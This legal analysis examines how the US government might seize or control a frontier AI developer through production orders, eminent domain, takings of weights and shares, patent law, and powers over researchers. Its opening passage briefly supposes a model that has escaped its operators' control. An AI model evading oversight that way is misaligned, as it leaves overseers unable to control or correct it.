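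"When war is imminent" is a much easier condition to meet. A president who expected an attack on Taiwan to draw in the United States could make that finding, and judges would be reluctant to dispute it. The finding would have to be about war with somebody, so the danger from a model that had escaped its operators' control, or from a criminal gang using one to break into hospitals, would not qualify, however serious it was.

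### The weights inside a seized data center

If a developer refuses a valid section 18 order and the president takes possession of its data center, the statute lets a federal agency "operate" the facility to produce the goods the government requires. An agency that took over an aircraft factory would expect to use the machine tools and blueprints it found there. Likewise, because a data center produces nothing without its software, officials could probably run the model on the developer's servers for as long as they held the building.

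Officials would have much less right to copy the weights and take them away. The owner is entitled to "rental" for the plant, which suggests that Congress expected the government to use the property and return it. If officials copied the weights to a Pentagon computer, the government would still have them after the rental ended. Officials could lawfully keep a copy if the weights were themselves the goods ordered, but the government would again have to argue that a file on a drive is an article. If several companies shared the building, officials would also need to avoid the files of customers who had not refused an order.

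Seizing the servers may not give the government a usable copy of the model's weights. A careful developer encrypts its weights and limits who can unlock them, and those people may work hundreds of miles from the servers. Avery kept running Montgomery Ward from outside by telephone. The executives of a seized AI company might be able to lock the government out of the company's data center, although any who willfully did so to avoid filling a valid order would risk up to three years in prison.

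## Eminent domain and the price of a taking

The wartime statutes let the government use a plant temporarily. To keep a developer's weights or shares permanently, the government would have to take title and pay for them. Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In principle it covers every kind of property, but nearly all the condemnation power that Congress has given the executive branch is for land.

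### The Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", limits the government's power to take property but does not grant that power. The Supreme Court recognized a federal power of eminent domain in *Kohl v. United States* (1875), but an official still needs a statute to use it. If an official takes property without one, the owner can ask for an injunction, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. Justice William Douglas argued in his concurrence there that only Congress can authorize a taking, because a taking obliges the government to pay and only Congress can authorize spending.

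A government lawyer could answer that Congress has already set up a permanent fund to pay court judgments. But Congress created that fund to settle lawsuits, and a president who used it to buy a frontier developer might spend a trillion dollars without a vote in Congress.

The public use requirement would rarely stop the government. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for redevelopment because it counted economic growth as a public purpose. Military use of a model, or safe custody of a dangerous one, is a much more traditional purpose. But the Court also said that a government may not use a public purpose as a pretext for helping a private party. A developer could raise that objection if a president took its weights and gave them to a politically friendly rival.

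Just compensation usually means the property's market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking, plus interest if the money comes later. Courts base the amount on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and they don't let Congress dictate it. The government can take property before paying for it. If Congress has authorized the taking, the owner normally can't block it because payment hasn't arrived, and has to sue for the money in the Court of Federal Claims.

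### Statutes for condemning property

The main federal condemnation law is in title 40 of the U.S. Code. *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023) lets an officer who already has authority to acquire real estate for public use go to court to condemn it. The next section provides a faster method, in which the government files a declaration of taking, deposits its own estimate of the compensation with the court, and gets title at once, even if the owner appeals. That method works only for land and for easements and rights of way over land.

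The government might use these sections to take a data center's building, since the Pentagon has separate authority to condemn land for making munitions. The taking would probably include the building's fixed wiring and cooling equipment, but probably not servers that a tenant can unbolt and remove, or the files on them.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 71.1 governs court cases to condemn "real and personal property", so it provides a procedure for taking things other than land, but it does not grant the power to take them. Congress has granted that power for a few kinds of property. The transportation secretary can requisition American-owned ships during a declared national emergency. The U.S. Code's *Condemnation of real property* requires condemnations of real property under the Atomic Energy Act to follow title 40, and the Act has a separate section on compensation for requisitioned property.

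Broader powers have lapsed, as the DPA's requisition title did in 1953. A 1941 law let President Roosevelt requisition military equipment, machinery and materials, and a 1942 law let the government condemn land together with personal property used on it. A developer could cite both laws as well as the DPA title.

The Stafford Act, the main law on disaster relief, has the best remaining text for the government. A copy of the U.S. Code checked in November 2025 allows the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to "procure by condemnation or otherwise" materials and facilities for emergency preparedness. An older version, in the U.S. Code's *Detailed functions of administration*, gives the agency's director the same power. The Act defines "materials" to include "technical information and processes" needed for emergency preparedness, and its definition of a hazard covers both natural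 and human-caused disasters.

A government lawyer could therefore argue that FEMA may condemn a copy of a model's weights. The argument would be most plausible during a large cyberattack, if the government needed the model to find and repair flaws in hospital or power systems. The developer would reply that Congress had medicines, shelters and equipment in mind, and that nobody is known to have used the section to take a company's central technology. A court applying the major questions doctrine would probably side with the developer. FEMA could not use the section to supply the Pentagon with a weapon, or to take shares, which are neither materials nor facilities.

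No current statute clearly lets the executive branch condemn model weights or a controlling block of stock in peacetime. Congress could pass such a statute quickly, and it has forced the transfer of businesses before. After the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, Congress required it and several other bankrupt railroads to hand over much of their property to a new company, Conrail. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the owners could sue for any shortfall in payment.

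### Patents and copyrights

Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, already lets the government use some of a developer's inventions and writings without permission. A patent owner whose invention the government uses without a license can sue only for money, not for an injunction. The Court of Federal Claims hears the suit and awards "reasonable and entire compensation".

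The rule also protects contractors working for the government with its authorization or consent. Congress added that protection in 1942 to clarify the position of wartime manufacturers, according to KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. The Pentagon could therefore let Google build a military model using a training method that OpenAI had patented. OpenAI could not stop the work or sue Google over it, but it could recover compensation from the government.

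The Congressional Research Service (1989) describes how judges first decided whether the government had "taken" a patent and then calculated the compensation. Judges usually base compensation on the royalty a willing licensee would pay. The government may also have to cover the legal fees of an owner who wins, but only if the owner is an independent inventor, a nonprofit or an organization with no more than 500 employees, which would exclude the largest developers.

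Copyright owners have a similar claim, generally with a three-year time limit. The claim would cover the code a developer's engineers write to train and run a model, but it may not cover the weights, because American copyright law requires a human author and a training process sets the weights automatically.

Section 1498 removes the owner's power to forbid use, but it does not require anyone to hand over secret code or weights. It would therefore help the government much less if the government did not already have a copy of the model. If a developer had installed a model on a classified government network and then ended the contract in a dispute over terms of use, officials could keep running it without a judge ordering them to stop on patent or copyright grounds. The government would owe money for any infringement, and the developer could still sue over the contract.

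Lawyers have disagreed about whether patents are property under the Takings Clause. The federal appeals court for patent cases rejected a patent owner's takings claim in *Zoltek v. United States* (2006). The copyright blog Copyhype reads that ruling only as a finding that section 1498 already gave the owner a remedy. The court withdrew its takings ruling in 2012, and in 2015 the Supreme Court approvingly quoted an old statement that the government cannot take a patent without paying.

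Trade secrets do not appear in section 1498. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to rely on the Takings Clause itself.

### Weights as a trade secret

The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Federal law let the agency use the data to judge competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret recognized by state law is property under the Takings Clause. The owner's central right in a secret is to exclude others from it, and disclosure destroys that right.

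The Court said that the agency's use or disclosure of Monsanto's data could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted later. From 1978 companies knew from the law how the agency would use and disclose their data, and Monsanto chose to submit its data anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

A frontier developer's weights fit the Court's description of a trade secret well, because they are valuable and the developer spends heavily to guard them. If officials published the weights, they would destroy this property by ending its secrecy.

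Copying the file and keeping the copy secret would less obviously be a taking. The government would point out that the developer still has its weights and can go on selling access to them. The developer has good replies from two later cases. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where California had required farms to admit union organizers for part of the year. The farms kept their land and stayed in business, but the state had appropriated their right to exclude people. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins that growers had to set aside for the government, the Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes a home.

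An order to hand over a copy of the model for the government to use would therefore probably be a taking. The developer's keeping the original matters more to the price than to whether there was a taking. The developer might lose no more than a license fee if officials used the copy only for their own work, but the loss could approach the model's full value if the copy leaked or officials gave it to a competitor.

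The purpose of the order also matters. Officials routinely demand confidential records from companies under subpoenas and laws such as section 705 of the DPA, and do not normally pay for them. A demand to examine a copy of the weights for dangerous abilities and then delete it would look like an inspection, but it would be hard to call it that if officials kept the copy and ran it for intelligence analysis.

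Congress might avoid paying compensation by requiring developers to deposit their weights as a condition of permission to sell a model. The government would rely on the part of *Monsanto* about data submitted after 1978, and developers would rely on *Horne*. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had agreed to the raisin rule by choosing to sell raisins, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special privilege that the government grants. He distinguished *Monsanto* by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A judge would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like pesticides or raisins, and developers' own warnings about their products would help the government. Even so, a developer could argue that Monsanto handed over data about its product's safety, while a deposit of weights would hand over the product itself.

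### Football teams and shares

Governments can condemn intangible property if the legislature lets them. In 1980 the owners of the Oakland Raiders planned to move the football team to Los Angeles, and the city of Oakland sued to take the franchise by eminent domain. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1982), the California Supreme Court found that nothing inherent in eminent domain excludes a team's contracts and league membership. It sent the case back for a trial on whether the taking was for a valid public use.

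Oakland still lost in 1985, when an appeals court ruled that the taking would burden interstate commerce because one city would be dictating where a nationwide league could play. That rule restricts states and cities, so it would not help a developer against Congress. A developer could more usefully point out that California's eminent domain law expressly covered property of any type, while title 40 covers land.

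The team's value also depended on its players and coaches, whom the city could not condemn. An AI developer presents the same problem because its engineers can leave even if the government owns all of its property.

A company's shares are easier to take than its team because courts already treat shares as separate property with an owner and a price. In *Offield v. New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad* (1906), the Supreme Court upheld a Connecticut law that let a railroad condemn a minority holder's stock in a smaller line it already controlled. The railroad had to pay for the stock, and the state had to authorize the taking by statute.

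### Running a business and closing one

A Supreme Court case about a Second World War seizure shows what the government might owe for temporarily using a developer. In May 1943, Roosevelt seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. At the Pewee Coal Company, the managers stayed on as government agents, and signs at the mines read "United States Property!" The government later argued that this had not been a real taking. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court disagreed and made the government cover about $2,200 of losses from a wage settlement the government had put into effect.

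In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry from 1942 to 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes, leaving the company nowhere else to serve its customers. A lower court awarded rent and payment for damage to the equipment, but the Supreme Court held that the company could also claim for the temporary loss of its customer routes. Normally an owner who loses a building gets nothing for lost goodwill, because the business can move. That reasoning did not apply here because the Army had taken over the business itself.

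A seized frontier developer could make a large claim under *Kimball*. If the government used all of the developer's computing power for three months, most of its customers would have to switch to a competitor, and some would not return. Its best model might also be out of date by the end of those three months. Rent for the servers would cover only a small part of that loss. Under *Pewee*, the developer could also claim any operating losses caused by the government's decisions, such as an order to run at full capacity for an agency that paid too little.

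Closing a business costs the government far less than taking it. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to shut so that their miners would move to more useful mines. The owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Supreme Court reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the gold mines. If the government wanted only to stop a model, it would therefore have a strong argument that it owed the developer no compensation.

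The developer could respond that an order that destroys all the value of its property is a taking even if the government doesn't use the property. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument for land in 1992, but suggested that owners of personal property should expect more regulation. The government also has precedents for destroying property in an emergency. In 1952 the Court denied compensation for oil depot buildings in Manila that the Army had blown up as Japanese troops approached. Officials who deleted weights to keep an invading army or a spy from getting them could rely on that decision.

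### The price of all the shares

The law professor Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares of a single class, trading at $2. The government could take every share for $200 million, or it could take 51 percent for $102 million and still choose the directors. The remaining shareholders might sue, and they would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running much as before.

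Anthropic's price is harder to determine. When Porcaro wrote on November 10, the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its initial public offering (IPO). On November 18 it sold shares at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the company's value at that close at $1.3 trillion, below the figure Oreskovic gave for the lower IPO price.

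The two totals probably count different shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as fully diluted, so it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the stock fell to $88.91 on the second day. At that price the company is worth about $1.2 trillion on the smaller count and $1.6 trillion on the larger one. The one-day fall changed the smaller figure by more than $100 billion, so both sides would fight over the date of the taking.

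Shareholders would also ask for more than the market price. Bidders in ordinary takeovers often pay a premium of around 25 percent, which would add about $300 billion to the smaller total. The government would answer that just compensation covers the value of the shares on the date of the taking, not what a buyer might have offered for the whole company.

Threats of seizure make compensation harder to calculate. If a president talked about seizing Anthropic and its shares fell by a third, the government could try to pay the lower price. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking, so the company would ask for the price before the threat. Anthropic would have a harder case if a separate export control order had first taken its models offline, because it would have to show that the order was a step toward the taking and not an independent measure against a real danger.

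Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if they fail commercially, with no "golden parachute" for investors. The Constitution would allow the government to pay a low price if the shares had truly lost their value. But since they wrote in August, Anthropic has gone public at a price that implied a value more than 50 percent above the $965 billion of its last private funding round, in May.

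### Two shares with no claim on profits

Porcaro's main argument is that the government might gain control of Anthropic without buying most of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its IPO filing, explains that the company has separated voting rights from rights to its profits. Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
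| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

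The general vote elects three of the seven directors. If the government bought every Class A and Class N share, for more than a trillion dollars, it would own all the profits but have only 49.9 percent of that vote. The founders could choose all three, and the trust would choose the other four.

If the government took Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares, it could elect the whole board. Porcaro asks what just compensation would be for two shares with no economic value. He doubts it would be zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but he thinks it could be far below $1.4 trillion and even "downright affordable".

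The rule that courts measure the owner's loss gives this argument some force. The trust receives no dividends and cannot use its share to enrich its trustees. It has lost a power to serve a mission, and that power has no market price. Porcaro adds that other shareholders may have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that the trust might act against their financial interests.

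The same method might work on other companies. Mark Zuckerberg has about 13 percent of Meta's stock but 61 percent of the votes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has 26 percent of the stock and appoints the entire board. But Zuckerberg's shares also carry a normal claim on profits, so they would cost far more than Anthropic's two.

### Objections to the cheap price

Porcaro's argument is about the price of the shares, but the government would first need the power to take them. He acknowledges that a court would have to find the seizure properly authorized and might be skeptical of such a novel step. Neither Title 40 nor FEMA's power covers stock. The president's power to confiscate foreign property under the sanctions law does not apply to shares owned by American founders and an American trust. Without a new act of Congress, the company could ask for an injunction, and the case might never reach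 the question of compensation.

A court might also put a much higher price on control, because a willing buyer would pay a great deal to run Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand before the IPO and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The government would reply that the trust could never have sold its share to the highest bidder. That is a fair point, but a judge may not want to let the government pay almost nothing for control of one of the most valuable companies in the world.

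The founders have a stronger claim than the trust. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they own about 240 million Class A shares each. Their combined shares are worth about $150 billion at the November 20 price. When the government takes part of an owner's land, it must also pay for any fall in the value of the rest. The founders could ask for the same treatment if losing the Class F share made their Class A shares less valuable. The government would object that a separate company owns the Class F share, but the founders own that company.

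Outside investors would have a weaker claim because the government would not have taken anything from them directly, and they never had control to lose. Amazon has 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all without general voting rights. If the share price fell by 30 percent after a seizure, investors as a whole would lose more than $350 billion. Outside investors could argue that the government had in effect taken their shares too, especially if it used the company to serve the military at a loss. The warning they received in the filing was about independent trustees with a public mission, and a court could find that it did not prepare them for control by the government as a customer acting in its own interest.

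A related claim failed after the government lent the insurer AIG $85 billion during the 2008 financial crisis and acquired almost 80 percent of the company. AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued through his company, Starr International. In 2015 a judge in the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court held in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. Anthropic's investors could face the same obstacle, and directors chosen by the government would be unlikely to sue the government on the company's behalf.

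Anthropic's charter might also frustrate a government that took only some of the controlling rights. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it goes 90 days with fewer than three founders, so officials who took over that company might lose the share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it slower to replace. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so taking the Class T share alone might not give lasting control.

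According to KSL, the company's public benefit purpose would still bind its directors even if an outsider such as the government obtained the Class T stock and elected them. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors who ignore that purpose, and in a listed company $2 million in shares is enough. The government could argue that national security is a public benefit, but the stated purpose is "the long-term benefit of humanity", so a plan to use the model against other countries would be open to challenge.

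Before the IPO, the charter also protected the weights. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) found that the charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. That notice would go to whoever held the trust's share, so a government that took the share would remove the outside check on a transfer to itself.

Finally, control of the board would not keep the business intact. Porcaro expects lawsuits, a market reaction and departing engineers. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. The company would still owe that money under its new directors. If customers and engineers left, the government could end up controlling a company that needed a rescue.

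### Stakes by agreement

An administration can get shares without eminent domain if the company agrees to issue them. In August 2025 the government acquired 433 million shares of the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion. Much of the money came from grants it had already promised Intel, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), which counts federal stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and he called the idea a "partnership".

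A company that sells shares willingly has no takings claim, but officials still need legal authority to spend the money. Frazier and Harrell (2025) discuss in *Scaling Laws* whether the Intel deal was legal. A stake the size of the government's in Intel would give it little control over Anthropic, because even if it held a tenth of the company, the founders would keep 50.1 percent of the general vote and the trust would keep its four directors. Officials would have to negotiate for a board seat or a veto over certain decisions to get significant influence.

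Consent can also be doubtful. If the Commerce Department offered to lift an export control order in return for free shares, Anthropic could argue that the government had forced it to give up property. When officials demand a payment without legal authority, courts call it an illegal exaction, and the company could sue to recover it. But Anthropic would have to be willing to sue the agency that could stop its foreign sales again.

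## Powers over the staff

Owning every share in Anthropic would not give the government a right to its engineers' labor. The government can restrict what employees do much more easily than it can compel them to train or run a model, because the Constitution bans forced labor and the statutes on defense orders bind the company rather than its employees. It can keep foreign citizens away from a model, as it did in June 2026, and prosecute people who reveal classified information, nuclear weapons data or an invention under a secrecy order.

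### The rule against forced labor

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. It binds private employers as well as governments. The leading cases on quitting a job concern poor laborers who took a few dollars in advance and then left.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled that a state can no more use the fear of prison to keep someone at work than it can use physical force. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, had signed on with an Alabama company in December 1907 for a year at $12 a month and received $15 in advance. He left after about five weeks. State law treated leaving without repaying the money as evidence of fraud, and Bailey could not testify about what he had intended. A court fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labor if he could not pay the fine and costs. The Supreme Court reversed his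 conviction. Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in the opinion, published by FindLaw, that breaking a work contract makes a worker liable for the employer's loss, "but not to enforced labor".

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He thought a state could back a fair labor contract with a criminal penalty as well as damages. The Court moved further from his view in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), a case in which Florida had fined a man $100 over a $5 advance. Justice Jackson, who later wrote the famous concurrence in the steel seizure case, explained that a state could not make quitting any part of a crime, because workers defend themselves against low pay and bad treatment mainly through "the right to change employers".

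In Bailey v. Alabama, Justice Hughes wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment protects people of every "race, color, or estate", which would include a researcher with a seven-figure salary. A developer can withhold shares that a departing researcher has not yet earned, and it may be able to sue for damages, but neither it nor a government that took it over could have the researcher arrested for leaving.

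Government lawyers could point out that both rulings concerned debts and state laws, and that Jackson accepted some duties "which society may compel", giving road work as an example. In 1916 the Court had upheld a Florida law that made men work on the roads for six ten-hour days a year. An administration might describe a few weeks spent securing a dangerous model as the same sort of civic duty. But the road law applied to nearly all able-bodied men between 21 and 45, and it had centuries of precedent. An order making a few hundred selected people do skilled work for months would lack both that breadth and that precedent, and no current statute authorizes one.

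Judges also refuse, under ordinary contract law, to order a person to perform a job. In the usual example, an English case from 1852, the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing only at one London theater and then accepted a better offer from another. The court forbade her to sing for the rival but would not make her sing for the first theater. One reason for the rule is that a court cannot tell whether a reluctant performer is really trying. Effort would be even harder to judge in AI research, since training runs often fail when everybody is doing their best.

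Few AI staff could face even an order like the one against Wagner, because California, where most frontier developers are based, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor.

### A draft of AI researchers

The main exception to the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude is military service. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the First World War draft. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that Congress's power to raise armies includes the power to compel people to serve in them. He dismissed the Thirteenth Amendment objection in one paragraph, saying he could not see how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could count as servitude. Congress could therefore draft a researcher into the military, even though it could not force the same person to stay in a civilian job.

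The president cannot start a draft alone. The Selective Service Act, which also contains the section 18 power over factories, has barred new inductions since July 1973, and declaring a national emergency does not lift the bar. Men aged 18 to 25 still have to register. If Congress revived the old system unchanged, the draft would miss most of the people the government wanted, because many leading researchers are older, are women, or are foreign citizens on temporary work visas.

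The laws on drafting doctors would be a better model for Congress. In 1950 it passed a special draft for physicians and dentists, covering men much older than ordinary draftees. In 1987 it told the Selective Service System to prepare a standby plan for health workers, which would register men and women in dozens of medical occupations. Using that plan would also require an act of Congress.

A draft of AI researchers would need a definition of who counts as one. Unlike doctors, they have no licenses that officials could use to find them and know what they are qualified to do, and at several developers the title "member of technical staff" covers people with very different jobs. Congress would have to set the age range, decide whether to include women and foreigners, and probably require companies to hand over staff lists. It would also have to decide how to treat researchers who object to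 one military use of AI but not to war in general. Under a 1971 Supreme Court ruling, only people who oppose all wars qualify as conscientious objectors.

A person drafted as an AI specialist could probably insist on AI work but could not choose the project, by the logic of *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953). In that case, a psychiatrist called up under the doctors' draft law complained that the Army had denied him both an officer's commission and proper medical duties. The government conceded that it had to use him in the medical field. The Court refused to order a commission and left his particular assignment to the Army.

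The Army could put such draftees to work on a model the government already held. Sending them back to their old jobs at a private developer under military orders would be much easier to challenge as forced civilian labor. Congress has been wary of compelling civilians to work. President Roosevelt asked in 1944 and 1945 for a law assigning civilians to war jobs, and the Senate rejected the final version. In May 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed the same day, by 306 to 13, but the Senate removed the draft provision. Neither plan became law, so no court had to rule on them.

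### Reservists and Detachment 201

Existing law allows the military to call up employees who are in the reserves. Once the president has declared a national emergency, 10 U.S.C. § 12302 (in a copy updated in March 2026) allows the military to order members of the Ready Reserve to active duty without their consent for up to 24 consecutive months. President George W. Bush invoked this power after the September 11 attacks.

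If Congress itself declares a war or an emergency, the U.S. Code (2011) allows a longer call-up, lasting until six months after the war or emergency ends. Congress also lets the president call up members of the Selected Reserve, the part of the reserves that trains regularly, for up to a year when there is no war or emergency.

Some technology executives now fall under these laws. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced a unit of part-time senior advisers, and in June 2025 the Army swore in its first four members as lieutenant colonels. MeriTalk lists them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. Three more joined in June 2026 from Cloudflare, a venture capital firm and the founding team of Facebook's AI research group.

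The three executives signed eight-year contracts and owe at least 112 hours of service a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). They are Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army assigns in advance to a post in an active unit. They belong to the Selected Reserve, so the Army could call them up under any of these powers. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, called Detachment 201's members "deployable assets" in an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

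A call-up would still do little to control a developer. It would remove an executive from the company without giving the military that executive's power to make company decisions. The Army also requires Detachment 201's members to withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests. A lawyer reviews each task they receive, and they may not help choose suppliers. The Army could relax its own rules, but a federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on government matters that affect their investments, unless they get a waiver. An OpenAI executive who owns OpenAI shares would therefore be among the least suitable people to run the company if the government seized it.

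Engineers would be more useful than executives, and the services have started to recruit them. Task & Purpose reports that the Army is offering commissions as captains and lieutenants to people with three to five years in technology jobs. The Navy is looking for software developers and early employees of startups. If many of an AI company's engineers joined, the military could order them to work on its own copy of the company's model. The engineers could ask for exemptions, since section 12302 requires officials to consider whether a reservist's civilian job is necessary to the national interest, but officials would decide.

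### The coal miners of 1946

The government came closest to controlling civilian workers when it seized most of the country's soft coal mines in May 1946. It signed a contract with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, for the period of government possession. That autumn Lewis asked for new terms, and on November 15 he announced that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. The miners' custom was "no contract, no work", so everybody understood the notice as a call to strike.

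The government sued on November 18. A judge immediately ordered Lewis and the union to withdraw the notice and stop encouraging a walkout. They ignored him, and by the deadline, mines producing most of the country's soft coal were idle. In December the judge held both in contempt and fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

Lewis had a serious legal defense, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stops federal courts from banning most strikes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect his strike. Chief Justice Vinson reasoned that general words such as "employer" and "persons" do not include the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. The Act therefore left courts free to stop strikes by the government's own employees, and Vinson had to decide whether the miners were government employees.

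Vinson concluded that the miners were federal employees for "the purposes of this case", but did not say that they were in every respect. He reasoned that Congress had meant a seized mine to become a government facility as fully as if the government owned it. The mines' private managers had stayed on, but officials could remove them. The government had negotiated pay, a safety code and a welfare fund with the union, and the mine owners were not parties to the deal. Lewis had written that 400,000 men "now serve the Government of the United States".

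In *United States v. United Mine Workers of America*, only five of the nine justices accepted that the Norris-LaGuardia Act did not apply. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a separate opinion that the government was "running" the mines, but not as an employer in the way the owners had been. His objection is somewhat persuasive, because the regulations left the mines' profits, losses and taxes with the companies.

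A government that seized a frontier developer would have to show that it had similarly replaced the company as employer. Its case would be strong if officials set the researchers' pay and conditions, but weak if they left the company's managers in charge and only required them to fill a particular military order. The staff could also point out that Vinson relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which has expired, and that section 18 keeps existing employment laws in force at a seized plant.

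If the government won that argument, it might also cite a federal law that makes it a crime for government employees to strike. But the main definition of a federal employee covers only people whom an official has appointed, and the government does not appoint people by seizing the building they work in.

### Striking and resigning

The coal order did not require any individual miner to work. Section 6 of the 1943 Act made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to encourage a strike at a seized plant or to pay the strikers, but Congress exempted anyone who had only stopped working or refused to accept a job.

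Telling a strike from a set of resignations could be difficult. In *France Packing Co. v. Dailey*, a trial judge read the 1943 Act as allowing each employee of a seized plant to leave for any reason. On appeal, Judge Biggs agreed with the majority that the company had accused its workers of a collective walkout that amounted to a strike, rather than of leaving individually.

Current law also distinguishes between stopping a strike and forcing individuals to work. Congress specified in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that nothing in it requires an individual to work without consent or makes it illegal for an individual to quit. The Supreme Court upheld an order against work stoppages in 1949. Annenberg Classroom's *Striking Workers Can Be Made To Return To Work* explains that the order was allowed because workers who can still quit are not in involuntary servitude.

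The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a court block a strike for about 80 days if it affects all or a substantial part of an industry and imperils national health or safety. The government doesn't have to seize anything first. A walkout at one large developer might meet that test if hospitals or power companies depended on its models.

The staff of a seized developer might respond as OpenAI's did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. If a seized developer's staff sent officials such a letter and stayed away until their demands were met, a judge could treat that as a strike. The judge could not order back anyone who took a job at Microsoft, because they would have resigned.

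The organizers would face the greatest legal risk. The Court also held in 1947 that Lewis and the union had to obey the judge's order until a court set it aside, even if the judge had no power to ban the strike. Researchers who organized a walkout in defiance of an injunction could therefore be punished for contempt even if they later won their appeal against the injunction.

Foreign staff are easier to pressure. An engineer on a common type of work visa who quits usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard suggests that officials could speed up renewals at cooperative companies and make visas harder to get elsewhere, which would steer people without ordering them to work. Explicitly threatening to deport an engineer for leaving would be much riskier, because the Supreme Court suggested in 1988 that such a threat could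 be coercive enough to create involuntary servitude.

### What leaves with the staff

A government that takes over an AI developer may gain less than it appears to, because staff can leave. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that such companies have no reliable method for making a leading model. Researchers make many decisions by judgment, often under time pressure, and much of what they know is not written down. A few specialists can make the difference between a leading model and an average one. Many of them are rich, and some care more about a company's mission than about its pay.

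jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a version of its model without certain refusals. The company complies, but the job takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors and customers become nervous. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders. Even an existing model that it obtained at the start would be behind its rivals within a quarter.

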